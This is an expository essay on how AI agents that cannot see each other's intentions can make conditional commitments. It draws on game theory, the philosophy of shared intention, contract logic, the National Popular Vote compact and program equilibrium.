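# Conditional commitments and cooperation among AI agents that cannot verify each other's intentions

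## What a conditional commitment is and what it requires

A conditional commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future conduct and that takes effect only if a stated condition is met, usually an action by another agent. For example, a buyer makes one by depositing money with a bank on terms that release it to the seller once the goods arrive. People, firms and governments use such arrangements when they deal with parties whose motives they cannot see, and AI researchers have taken them up for the same reason. Software agents now buy services, exchange information and delegate work to one another on behalf of different owners, who can rarely inspect each other's agents. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe that people have cooperated throughout history without knowing one another's intentions, and they credit legal contracts and the institutions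 that enforce them. To determine whether AI agents can have an equivalent, we first need to distinguish a commitment from an announcement.

### Intentions, promises and commitments

An intention is a plan that an agent may keep to itself and may drop when it finds a better one. A promise is a statement to another agent that one will do something, whether or not anything enforces it. Because a promise is made to someone, the promiser cannot cancel it just by changing its mind. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests language models in a simulated workplace chat. It argues that the power to release an agent from its promise depends on standing rather than rank, and that the recipient of the promise has standing but a bystander does not.

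Many promises are cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and give the listener no way to check them. The paper argues that such messages can still be useful. If two colleagues want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the other has good reason to believe her, because their interests coincide and she would gain nothing by sending him to the wrong place.

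A commitment does not depend on shared interests in this way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) says that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor worse off. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Whatever does the binding is a commitment device. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) divides these devices into "soft" ones, which change the agent's incentives, for instance through a penalty for breach, and "hard" ones, which remove options altogether, as when an invading force burns its boats. An agent can also commit itself without promising anything. If the invaders burned their boats secretly at night, they would lose their retreat, but the defenders would not know and would behave as before.

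Promises and commitments can both be conditional. According to *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), a formal treatment of promises among autonomous agents, an agent can promise only its own behaviour, and "I will do this if that happens" remains an offer until the speaker also promises to see to the condition. Another agent may supply the condition if the speaker promises to obtain it from that agent. By this standard, "I will cooperate if you do" is by itself only an offer, although in ordinary English it is a conditional promise.

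An unconditional offer of help is generous, but it gives the other side no reason to yield. In *Trilemma* (2026), language-model agents acted for two employees who competed for the same one of two tickets. Of 180 agents, 31 offered the other side a favour, such as a review or a handover, but few made it conditional on the other employee giving way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mostly pledged support "regardless of who ends up on the ticket". An agent cited an unconditional offer among its reasons for taking the less attractive ticket in only one run. There were too few conditional offers to show whether they would have done better.

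### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A small game shows what a condition adds to a commitment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two people each own a cap and would rather have the other's. Suppose that agents A and B both value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to give its cap away ("cooperate") or keep it ("defect"). If both give, each has a cap worth 2. If both keep, each has a cap worth 1. If one gives and the other keeps, the keeper has both caps, worth 3 together, and the giver has nothing.

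| A's payoff, then B's | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Either way, A does better by defecting. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Each agent can reach this conclusion knowing only its own payoffs. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment on a game of this form in 1950, and Albert Tucker later came up with the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name.

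Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both agents defect, an agent that switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, an agent that switches to defecting rises from 2 to 3. If only one cooperates, that agent can rise from 0 to 1 by defecting. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the players. It also depends on the strategies available to them, so the equilibria may change if the agents can do more than choose between giving and keeping.

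Talking does not change the agents' incentives. Farrell and Rabin test a message about what a speaker plans to do by asking whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true, and whether the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to carry out the plan. "I will cooperate" fails both tests here. A would like B to believe it whether or not A plans to cooperate, and if B does believe it, A still does better by defecting.

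Every proposal to make agents' intentions visible faces a further difficulty. If A sincerely intends to cooperate and B is certain of this, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B defects. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the game involves no hidden information, so better understanding and communication do not solve it. To have a reason to cooperate, B would have to learn that A's cooperation depends on B's own. People sometimes do cooperate in such games, and Farrell and Rabin read the experiments as evidence that many players want to cooperate when the other does. The payoffs in the table are wrong for such players, who are playing a game in which cooperation is easier to achieve.

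### What a condition adds

A commitment device does not help A if it can only bind A to a fixed action. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so B defects. A then receives 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have received without the device. If A binds itself to defect, B's best reply is also to defect, and both receive 1, so A gains nothing.

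Suppose instead that A commits to cooperate if and only if B does, and B moves first. Because A will match B's move, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. B therefore does best by cooperating, and A gets 2 as well. A gives up the chance of getting 3, but that chance was small because B would not have cooperated with an agent that was free to defect.

A's commitment to cooperate if and only if B does contains two promises: to cooperate if B has cooperated, and to defect if B has defected. The device has to enforce only the first. A will want to keep the second anyway, because defecting when B has defected gives it 1 instead of 0. But A is tempted to break the first, because defecting when B has cooperated gives it 3 instead of 2. A soft device therefore needs to penalize only that breach, and any penalty above 1 is enough because it brings A's payoff from defecting below 2.

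### Who commits, and on what terms

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. A commitment is unilateral if a single agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several agents consent. It is also either unconditional, if it fixes an act outright, or conditional, if the act depends on what others do or on events.

The simplest unilateral, unconditional commitment is an act that is hard to undo, such as a large firm's adoption of a technical standard, which smaller firms can then plan around. Unilateral conditional commitments are harder to construct, probably because the agent has to bind itself to a pattern of responses. For example, a US state that joins the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact pledges to award all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states pledge the same. Dafoe and colleagues use this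 compact to show that the categories can overlap. Each state's pledge is unilateral and conditional, but the pledges together can be equivalent to one multilateral, unconditional commitment.

Legal contracts are the standard multilateral commitments, and they can also be conditional, as when a contract obliges the seller to deliver if the buyer pays. Language-model agents can already negotiate rough equivalents. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), two agents playing a board game have eight turns to negotiate a contract, and if they don't agree, there is none. Under one kind of contract, an agent's score immediately drops to 0 if it cannot make a transfer it owes. Under another, a player can offer up to 20 points that are due only on a successful finish.

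A multilateral contract would also get A and B out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if its only clause were "both parties cooperate". The clause contains no condition, but the contract binds neither agent until both have signed. If either refuses, both defect and receive 1, so each does better to sign and receive 2.

### What the result assumes

B cooperated in the example because three conditions held, each of which can fail: A's commitment was binding, B knew of it, and A could observe B's move before making its own.

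If A's promise isn't binding, A will want to break it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume illustrated the problem with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would profit from the other's help, but the farmer who would have to help first expects nothing in return once his neighbour's harvest is in. He therefore doesn't help, and both lose their crops. In the table, B foresees that A will defect to get 3, which would leave B with 0 for cooperating, so B defects.

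A's commitment leads to cooperation only if B is confident enough that it is genuine. Suppose B assigns probability *p* to A being bound and expects an unbound A to defect. Cooperating then gives B an expected payoff of 2*p*, while defecting gives B 1 whether or not A is bound, so B cooperates only if *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.4, B defects even if A's commitment is genuine, and each agent gets 1, as it would have without the commitment.

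B needs no more than this, because B moves first and A responds. When neither agent can see the other's move before acting, A must also ask what B knows and what B thinks A knows, and B must ask the same about A. The limiting case is common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late. Each student may still believe that no other student knows. Once a student announces it to the class, everyone knows that everyone has heard.

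A must also be able to read B's move accurately. Suppose A reads it correctly with probability *q* and is equally likely to misread cooperation and defection. If B cooperates, it gets 2 when A reads the move correctly and 0 when A does not, for an expected payoff of 2*q*. If B defects, it gets 1 when A reads the move correctly and 3 when A does not, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2*q*. B therefore does better to cooperate only if *q* exceeds three quarters. If A is right only 70 per cent of the time, B does better to defect, even if A is honest and firmly bound. If the two have to move at the same time, A cannot read B's move before choosing its own.

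The example also assumed that B has the payoffs in the table and that only one of the two agents made its conduct conditional.

### What an agent can verify

Verifying something about an agent means getting evidence for it beyond the agent's own word. The evidence may concern the agent's intention, its program or its conduct, and each kind supports different conclusions.

Evidence of an intention shows what an agent plans at present. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä's essay on AI systems of comparable power, defines "commitment ability" as an agent's capacity to make others' expectations of its future behaviour match its own expectations or its genuine intentions. She distinguishes this from commitment mechanisms, which an agent uses to bind itself more firmly to an act in a way outsiders can see. The distinction is useful because others could read an agent's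 intentions perfectly and the agent could still change its mind.

An agent's program is the code that produces its choices, along with the trained numerical values if the system is learned. Evidence about the program can show how the agent would respond in situations that have not arisen. Conduct is what the agent does, and a record of it covers only the situations the agent has met. If nobody has yet cooperated with A, the record can't show how A treats agents that cooperate. Conduct can also be checked before the agent acts. In the system that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, software outside the agent examines each action before it runs and blocks any that lacks a proof of compliance with the contract, without ever examining the agent's internal reasoning.

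The two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma need different evidence. A has to verify B's conduct, because A's condition refers to it. B has to act before A does, so B needs evidence of A's program or of the device that binds A. Neither needs evidence of what the other intends, and the case of the sincere A showed that intention alone would not be enough.

### How AI agents differ from people

People can also sign contracts and build reputations. But unlike with a person, someone can, at least in principle, copy a software agent, read its decision procedure line by line, rewrite it overnight, or delete it and start another. These possibilities help some commitments and undermine others.

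Hammond and colleagues note that one can run the same code many times on different inputs, so B could in theory test a copy of A before dealing with A itself. Copying also makes it harder to say whose reputation is at stake, and they suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that a record of past conduct can be tied to a particular agent.

Inspection has the greatest theoretical promise because one agent might be able to read another's code. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. Leskelä suggests that inspection may be difficult because systems that emerge from large-scale training may be as opaque as brains. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons, but she observes that they still don't understand most of its functions. Two AI systems with separate training histories might also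 understand each other less well than two human strangers do, since people share an evolutionary history and are adapted to social life.

An owner can also alter an agent after someone has inspected it, which *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists among the problems of committing through code. But this malleability makes some new commitments possible. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could bind itself to erase a secret it has just learned, which no person can reliably do.

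The threat of a ruined reputation may not deter anyone from breaking a commitment, because a deployer can remove an agent that has broken its word and launch another under a new name. The law alone does not solve this problem. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an AI agent is not generally a legal person that can be held liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be. They also note that a legal duty would not in itself give the agent a reason to care about breaking it.

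### Where the main views part

Some researchers want agents to read one another's programs, which would support the assumption that B can know of A's commitment. In this approach, which game theorists call program equilibrium, A's program is its commitment, so B can learn the terms by reading it. A also has less need to observe B's move, because A's program can depend on B's program instead.

Those who think the commitment must be common knowledge criticize the same assumption as too weak. If the message announcing the commitment can get lost, A may be unsure that B knows of it even when B does. These critics argue that this doubt can cause joint action to fail.

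Another group would check agents' conduct instead of their intentions. They defend the assumptions that the commitment binds and that A can observe whether B has met the condition, but they rely on deposits, penalties or software that blocks a breach, rather than on the agent itself, to make the commitment binding. Cooperation then depends much less on trust in the agent's character and more on trust in the enforcement device.

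According to the warning against committing too early, commitments are dangerous because they can bind. A does not run this risk in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its conditional commitment leaves it with at least 1 whatever B does. The risk does arise in the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, and wins only if the other driver has not done the same.

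## Whether "I will if you will" binds anyone

A conditional commitment works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma when one agent makes it and the other moves first. The outcome is less clear when both agents say "I will cooperate if you do". If both statements are binding promises, the agents keep their word if they both cooperate, but also if they both defect, because each promised to cooperate only if the other did. An agent breaks its promise only by defecting while the other cooperates.

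The two promises therefore rule out one-sided defection, but the agents keep them whether both cooperate or both defect. Both agents would rather have 2 than 1, but neither is obliged to do anything.

The promises still have some use. If an outside party will enforce B's promise, and B can see what A does, A can oblige B to cooperate by cooperating first, and A then gets 2 instead of 1. This doesn't work if they must move at the same time, or if neither trusts the enforcement enough to go first. Each can then wait for the other forever without breaking its word. In promise theory, too, neither agent is bound to act, because a bare conditional is only an offer. Each could try to complete its offer by promising to obtain the other's cooperation, but so far the other has made only an offer of its own.

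### Whether two promises make an agreement

Ordinary agreements don't have this gap. If two people agree to meet for lunch, both have to go, and they break the agreement if both stay at home. Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, rejects the standard view that an agreement is just an exchange of promises, and argues that everyday agreements are typically joint decisions.

*Joint Practical Deliberation* (De Kenessey, 2017) sets out Gilbert's argument, from another paper that year, against treating agreements as exchanges of promises. An exchange of promises would have to reproduce three features of an agreement: each party is actually obligated to do its part, neither is obligated before the other, and if one defaults, the other no longer has to perform.

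In Gilbert's example, Rita and Peter have two pets to look after. Peter suggests that Rita walk Fido while he grooms Tibbles, and Rita says "Fine!" If they had simply exchanged promises, whoever spoke first would have been obligated first. If Rita failed to walk Fido, Peter would still have to groom Tibbles, because one person's broken promise does not normally cancel another's.

Peter can remove the time gap by promising to groom Tibbles if Rita promises to walk Fido. Both obligations then begin when Rita promises, but each person remains bound even if the other defaults. To fix that, Peter also has to make his obligation depend on Rita's performance. He promises that if Rita makes a matching promise, he will groom Tibbles if she walks Fido, and Rita makes the matching promise. The obligations now begin together and depend on each other, but Rita and Peter can satisfy them without walking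 Fido or grooming Tibbles.

De Kenessey thinks this final problem cannot be solved with promises. He thinks two promises can depend on each other only if each is conditional on the other's fulfilment, and two people can always keep such promises by doing nothing. A joint decision avoids this problem because it specifies which combinations of actions are permitted. Rita and Peter's decision permits only the combination in which she walks Fido and he grooms Tibbles, so they violate it if both do nothing. If Rita defaults, Peter cannot make the pair comply whatever he does, so the decision no longer gives him a reason to do his part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B would similarly choose one cell of the payoff table together, instead of each promising a response to the other's move.

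The 2011 essay *Agreement as Joint Promise* defends the older view by placing the dependence in the parties' motives. It holds that each party promises because she believes she will do so if and only if the other does. The promises themselves can then be unconditional, so nobody can keep them by doing nothing. However, this seems to leave open why Peter may stop once Rita has defaulted, since his motive for promising is in the past and his promise doesn't mention her performance. Commercial contracts handle this with a separate rule that releases one side after a serious breach by the other.

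Designers of artificial agents can copy that arrangement. The contract binds each agent only if the other also signs. Both then have an unconditional duty to cooperate, though a separate clause releases an agent whose partner has already defaulted. If both agents miss the same deadline, both are in breach, because neither defaulted before the other.

### Making the condition the other's commitment

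The contract just described depends on a signature, whereas "I will cooperate if you do" depends on an act. Velleman's *How To Share An Intention* (1997) uses a similar change of condition to explain how two people can make one decision, following Gilbert's *Walking Together* (1990). In Gilbert's account, each person expresses a conditional commitment on the understanding that nobody is committed until everyone has done the same. On this reading, "I will if you will" means roughly "I'm willing if you're willing", a condition that can be met in conversation before anyone acts.

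Velleman asks how two people can share an intention when an intention is what settles a question. If one person has already settled whether they will both go for a walk, the other seems to have nothing left to settle. To answer this, he borrows the philosopher John Searle's view that an intention is a representation that causes behaviour by representing itself as causing it. Velleman argues that spoken words can cause behaviour in the same way. For example, a man who can't quite get out of his armchair might announce that he is going for a walk. If he then stays put, he will have said something false, and his dislike of that may be enough to get him up.

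Suppose one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and another answers "Then I will". Before the answer, the first speaker could stay at home and still have spoken truly, but now neither person can. Each statement has met the other's condition, and together they amount to an unconditional decision that neither person made alone. Velleman adds that the first speaker must also recognize the reply as a commitment. People in conversation usually take this recognition for granted, but agents that exchange messages over an unreliable network cannot.

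Velleman's account has a weakness when agents cannot see one another's intentions. He notes that an insincere "I promise" is still a promise, but an insincere "I intend" is not an intention, because the words must tend to move the speaker to act. If B's "Then I will" is insincere, A's condition has not been met, and A cannot tell. A would be safer making its condition something public, such as a promise or a signed contract, but B would then need a reason to keep its word other than a dislike of having spoken falsely.

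### The objection that nobody has decided anything

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, argues that two people who each commit on condition that the other does are not thereby committed unconditionally. Suppose that Bob is committed to a walk on condition that Sue is, and Sue is committed on condition that Bob is. It follows only that Bob is committed if Bob is committed. Roth compares this to intending to go cycling tomorrow on condition that one intends to at the time, which leaves open whether one will go. Bob can also change his mind without violating a commitment, because once he drops his intention, Sue's condition fails, her commitment lapses, and the condition on his own commitment fails too.

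Roth argues that making Bob's commitment depend on Sue's conditional commitment instead doesn't help, because Sue would first have to form that conditional commitment, and it would suffer from the same circularity. He also points out that moving from a conditional intention to an unconditional one is not always desirable. If two people each intend to shoot the other on condition that the other intends to shoot, we would hope that neither forms an unconditional intention to shoot.

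Even meeting the condition does not explain why one person would owe the other anything. Someone who intends to go cycling if it is sunny does not owe it to anyone to go when the sun comes out. But people who walk together do seem to owe each other something. If Jack strides ahead, Sue is entitled to complain in a way that a passer-by is not. Roth proposes that partners can act directly on each other's intentions, as people act on their own earlier decisions without making them again. This gives each partner some authority over the other, which the owners of competing software agents would probably be reluctant to grant.

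Rachar (2023), in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency*, defends Velleman's approach. Rachar concedes to Roth that two conditional intentions settle nothing if the condition determines whether each intention exists at all. But the condition can instead be part of what a person already intends, such as "to walk if you intend likewise". That intention constrains her before the condition is met, since she should not, for example, make other plans that would rule out the walk.

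Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, had found this version too easy to escape. If someone intends to pay $1,000 so long as he doesn't snap his fingers in the next minute, he can fulfill his intention by paying or by snapping his fingers. Similarly, someone who intends to walk if her partner does can drop her intention and expect her partner to do the same, so that the condition is not met.

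Rachar replies that preventing a condition from being met is not a way of carrying out a conditional intention. A nurse who intends to change a patient's drip tomorrow if he is still alive does not carry out her intention by killing him. Rachar admits that some conditional plans, which he calls precautionary, leave people free to prevent the condition. Someone who plans to protest if there is more violence may try to stop the violence. People who want to do something together have a different kind of plan, because each hopes that the other will also intend to do it, and each is committed to not undermining the other's intention.

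Bob also escapes only if he can change his mind without penalty. If he would lose a deposit by backing out, for example, changing his mind doesn't release him or Sue. But this answers only part of Roth's objection. Even if neither agent can withdraw, "A is bound if B is" and "B is bound if A is" can both be true when neither is bound.

The wording of the conditions also creates a problem. If A and B each intend to act only if the other has an unconditional intention to act, neither condition is met, because both intentions are conditional. Rachar shows that requiring a conditional intention of a particular form instead only reproduces the mismatch one level up. One could give one party a simpler condition than the other, but then their intentions would not be symmetrical.

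Velleman's solution is for each party to intend to act if the other intends "likewise". Nobody can fully spell this out, since each intention refers to the other, but he argues that two intentions left incomplete at the same point are still alike. Roth objects that the intentions must have contents before anyone can compare them. Rachar sides with Velleman and borrows one of his examples, a British publisher's notice that allows a book to be resold only if the seller imposes a similar condition on the next buyer. Readers understand the notice even though they could never write out the whole chain of conditions.

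Other philosophers have suggested that the two intentions need only have the same wording. Velleman objects that the same words might mean different things to different speakers. This objection is weaker when the speakers are programs written in the same language.

### How conditional commitments become unconditional

The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that the meaning of agents' messages should be public, because no agent can check what another believes or wants. He and his colleagues later developed an account of commitments for systems of software agents that does not refer to intentions. They write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

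A seller's offer to deliver goods in return for payment is therefore C(seller, buyer, payment, delivery). If the buyer pays, the commitment becomes unconditional and the seller owes delivery. Computer scientists call this step detachment. Delivery then discharges the commitment. This notation avoids the puzzle about owing the weather a bike ride, because every commitment names the party the debtor owes.

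Suppose the buyer makes the mirror-image commitment, C(buyer, seller, delivery, payment). The buyer will pay if the seller delivers, and the seller will deliver if the buyer pays. Until one of them acts, neither commitment detaches, and both can wait indefinitely without owing anything. Either can end the deadlock by performing first, but a buyer who pays first has exchanged money for a claim against the seller that is worth only as much as the enforcement behind it.

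The deadlock remains if each party's condition is the other's commitment rather than the other's act. Suppose the seller is committed to deliver if the buyer has an unconditional commitment to pay, and the buyer is committed to pay if the seller has an unconditional commitment to deliver. Neither commitment becomes unconditional, because each would do so only after the other had. The parties can escape the deadlock only if each accepts the other's conditional commitment as meeting its own condition.

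### A logic in which crossed promises bind

Massimo Bartoletti and Roberto Zunino made this possible in a logic of contracts, which they used in *A Calculus of Contracting Processes* (2010). In their example, Alice will lend Bob her toy airplane if he lends her his bike, and Bob will lend Alice his bike if she lends him her airplane.

Let *a* stand for "Alice lends the airplane" and *b* for "Bob lends the bike". Using ordinary implication, Alice's promise is *b* → *a* and Bob's is *a* → *b*. Together, these formulas imply that *a* and *b* are either both true or both false. They don't imply that either child lends anything, because both formulas are true even if neither child lends a toy.

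Bartoletti and Zunino therefore add a second connective, contractual implication, written ↠. Alice's promise becomes *b* ↠ *a*, and Bob's becomes *a* ↠ *b*. Besides a trivial axiom that a contract asking for nothing and giving nothing always holds, the connective obeys two rules:

- If *p* ↠ *q* holds, it still holds when one strengthens what it asks for or weakens what it gives. Formally, *p′* → *p*, *p* ↠ *q* and *q* → *q′* together yield *p′* ↠ *q′*.
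- If *p* ↠ *p* holds, then *p* holds.

Both loans follow from these rules. Bob's contractual promise, *a* ↠ *b*, implies the ordinary one, *a* → *b*. To see this, suppose *a* is true. Then *b* → *a* is also true, so the first rule turns *a* ↠ *b* into *b* ↠ *b*, and the second rule gives *b*. Given *a* → *b*, the first rule turns Alice's promise, *b* ↠ *a*, into *a* ↠ *a*, and the second gives *a*. Since *a* → *b*, we also have *b*, so Alice has to lend the airplane and Bob has to lend the bike.

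The second rule would be absurd for ordinary implication. Every statement implies itself, so every statement would be provable, including that Alice gives Bob her house. Contractual implication avoids this problem because *p* ↠ *p* is not automatically true and has to follow from promises someone has made.

Under the rule, a commitment conditioned on itself can bind someone, which Roth denies. Let *x* be 1 if Alice is bound and 0 if she isn't, and let *y* be the same for Bob. The crossed promises give *x* = *y* and *y* = *x*, which have two solutions, (0, 0), where neither is bound, and (1, 1), where both are. Detachment starts with nobody bound and adds only the obligations that events force, so it stops at (0, 0). Contractual implication gives (1, 1). The equations don't determine which solution holds, so the parties need a convention.

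### What justifies the stronger rule

The best argument for choosing (1, 1) is that both children get what they asked for. Both want to swap, and neither has to lend a toy without gaining a claim to the other's. Under the weaker rule, two sincere, matching offers would bind neither child. The stronger rule also doesn't create obligations that nobody agreed to. If Bob had asked for Carol's skates instead of the airplane, and Carol had offered nothing, neither Alice nor Bob would owe anything.

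However, if Alice lends the airplane and Bob breaks his word, she is left with only a claim against him. Contractual implication effectively replaces the condition "if Bob lends the bike" with "if Bob is obliged to lend the bike", so Alice should accept the change only if she has some confidence that Bob will meet that obligation. If she wants to have the bike before she lends the airplane, she should use the ordinary conditional and accept that Bob may want the same assurance about the airplane.

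Roth's example of the two shooters shows a further limit. If each says "I will shoot if you do" and we read the statements as contractual implications, it follows that both must shoot. Likewise, two governments that each threaten to retaliate if the other attacks would be obliged to go to war. The rule is justified only if each speaker wants the condition to come true, as in the plans that Rachar calls non-precautionary. "I will lend you my airplane if you lend me your bike" offers a trade, whereas "I will shoot if you shoot" is meant to stop the other person from shooting. Since the two sentences have the same form, an agent has to say which kind it means. A system that treated every "if" as a contractual implication would oblige agents to carry out their mutual threats.

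### Signing in sequence

Agents can avoid the problem without a new logic by using a contract to cooperate that binds neither of them until both have signed. A can sign first and expect B to follow, because B prefers 2 to 1. A has no obligation until B signs, so it does not risk cooperating alone.

Velleman's walkers do the same thing. The first says "I will if you will", and the second replies "Then I will", which leaves no condition open. This is the asymmetrical arrangement that sacrifices reciprocity. The loss may matter for a theory of shared intention, but two agents that want a binding contract can do without reciprocity.

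Sequential signing gives the second signer an advantage. While A's signed offer is open, A has to be ready to perform, but B is free to look for something better. Suppose A turns down another partner and B then receives a better offer, worth 2.5. B takes it, and A may be left with nothing. A can limit this risk by setting an expiry date. In a larger group, everyone may prefer to sign last, and the last to sign may demand better terms because the others have already signed. The agents also need a way to know that the signatures have arrived.

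### Making each commitment depend on the others

The alternative is for every agent to sign the same conditional commitment, in any order or all at once. This treats the agents equally, but the wording of the condition matters. If it requires that the others be bound, the circle returns, and the agents need contractual implication or another convention to resolve it. (Programs that can read or simulate one another have further options, including one based on Löb's theorem in mathematical logic.) If the condition requires only that the others have signed, there is no circle, because whether an agent has signed doesn't depend on whether anyone is bound.

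The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, whose members pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, uses this kind of condition. It takes effect once states with a majority of the electoral votes, at least 270 of 538, have enacted it "in substantially the same form". A state's enactment counts toward that total even while its own law is still conditional. If each state had instead promised to award its votes this way "if enough other states do", the compact would have stalled, because the states choose their electors on the same day and none could wait to see what the others did.

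A state can therefore join early without having to give its electoral votes to a candidate most of its own voters rejected while other states keep theirs for their local winners. Maryland became the first member in 2007, but it continues to award its electoral votes under its old rules until the threshold is reached. When Maine joined in April 2024, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had enacted the compact. Together they had 209 electoral votes, 61 short of the threshold, so the compact did not bind any of them in that November's presidential election. It will bind all its members at once when a new state brings the total to at least 270.

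The phrase "in substantially the same form" serves the same purpose as Velleman's "likewise". The states don't have to spell out an endless chain of conditions, because officials can compare two statutes and judge whether they match.

The compact also deals with Bob's change of mind. If its members have exactly 270 electoral votes and one of them repeals its law, the total falls below the threshold and every member is released. A state legislature might do this in October if it expected its own voters' favourite to lose the national vote. Under the compact, therefore, a withdrawal made in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified. As terms end on 20 January, a member has to withdraw by about 20 July to be free in that year's election. How firmly this rule binds a state depends on whether the courts would enforce it,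 and opponents argue that the compact is invalid without the consent of Congress.

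## The case for reading each other's programs

Two agents that act at the same time cannot respond to each other's moves, but each can respond to the other's program if it can read it. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace this idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard. Moshe Tennenholtz later formalized it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his game, each agent's owner submits a program to a shared computer, which runs all the programs and lets each one read the others as files. In one example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both would rather have all the space open than none of it, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs.

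### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution is a one-line program that compares its own text with the other program's text, cooperates if they are identical, and defects if they are not.

If both owners submit this program, the texts match, so both agents cooperate and get 2. If B's owner submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program defects. B then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so its owner has no reason to switch. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once and nobody fines a defector.

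The program also avoids the circularity that arose when two agents each said "I will if you will", because its condition concerns the other program's text, and whether two texts match does not depend on what either program does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, turns this into a general rule that a commitment device may respond to the other side's device but not to the other side's final act. The paper gives the example of two shops that both advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. The problem disappears if each shop promises to respond to the price printed in the other's advertisement, because the printed price is fixed.

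A device can also cooperate with devices that are not exact copies of it. In another of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, each spouse gets 2 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or goes without one, gets at most 1 because the other spouse's flexible lawyer will fight. This works only because the lawyers can tell which type they are facing.

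### What programs can enforce

Tennenholtz's construction supports many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. The result depends on each player's punishment level, which is the most a player can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this level is 1, because an agent whose opponent defects can get 1 by defecting too.

Suppose every owner submits the same program, which lists a strategy for each player and a way for the others to punish that player. If all the texts match, each agent plays its listed strategy. If one player's text differs, all the others carry out the punishment for that player. Nobody gains by deviating from a plan that gives each player at least as much as they could get while being punished. Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs is available in program equilibrium exactly when it meets this requirement and the players can produce it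 by acting independently, with or without randomizing. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but there are others. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. So are two programs under which A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time. A then averages 1 and B averages 2.5, and any other program A's owner submitted would get at most 1. The owners still have to agree on an equilibrium, and B's owner may insist on the one that favors B.

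Kalai and colleagues extend the range of outcomes with an example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two firms that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. The firms would do best to take turns, but they meet only once. If each firm's program randomizes independently, sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. If both enter with the same probability, they do best at 5/9, which earns each firm about 2.78 on average.

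A joint lottery does better, giving each firm an average of 5. Each firm's device contains a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to decide who enters. For example, the first firm enters if the result is below one half, and otherwise the second does. If either firm picks its number evenly at random, the result is also evenly random, so the other firm cannot rig it. If the plans differ, both devices use their fallback acts, which the firms choose as punishments.

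The published version of the paper, *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), concludes that the potential of conditional commitments is "essentially unlimited" in two-player games. In a single game where players choose commitment devices, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their punishment levels is an equilibrium outcome. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can decline to use a device and play the original game. But the theorem covers only players who can see each other's devices and know each other's payoffs, and hidden preferences create further problems.

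### One changed character

Exact matching is a poor rule for agents written by different people. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to make Tennenholtz's program defect. If one company's programmer leaves an extra space at the end of a line, both agents defect and get 1 each, even though their owners wanted the same thing and wrote the same rule.

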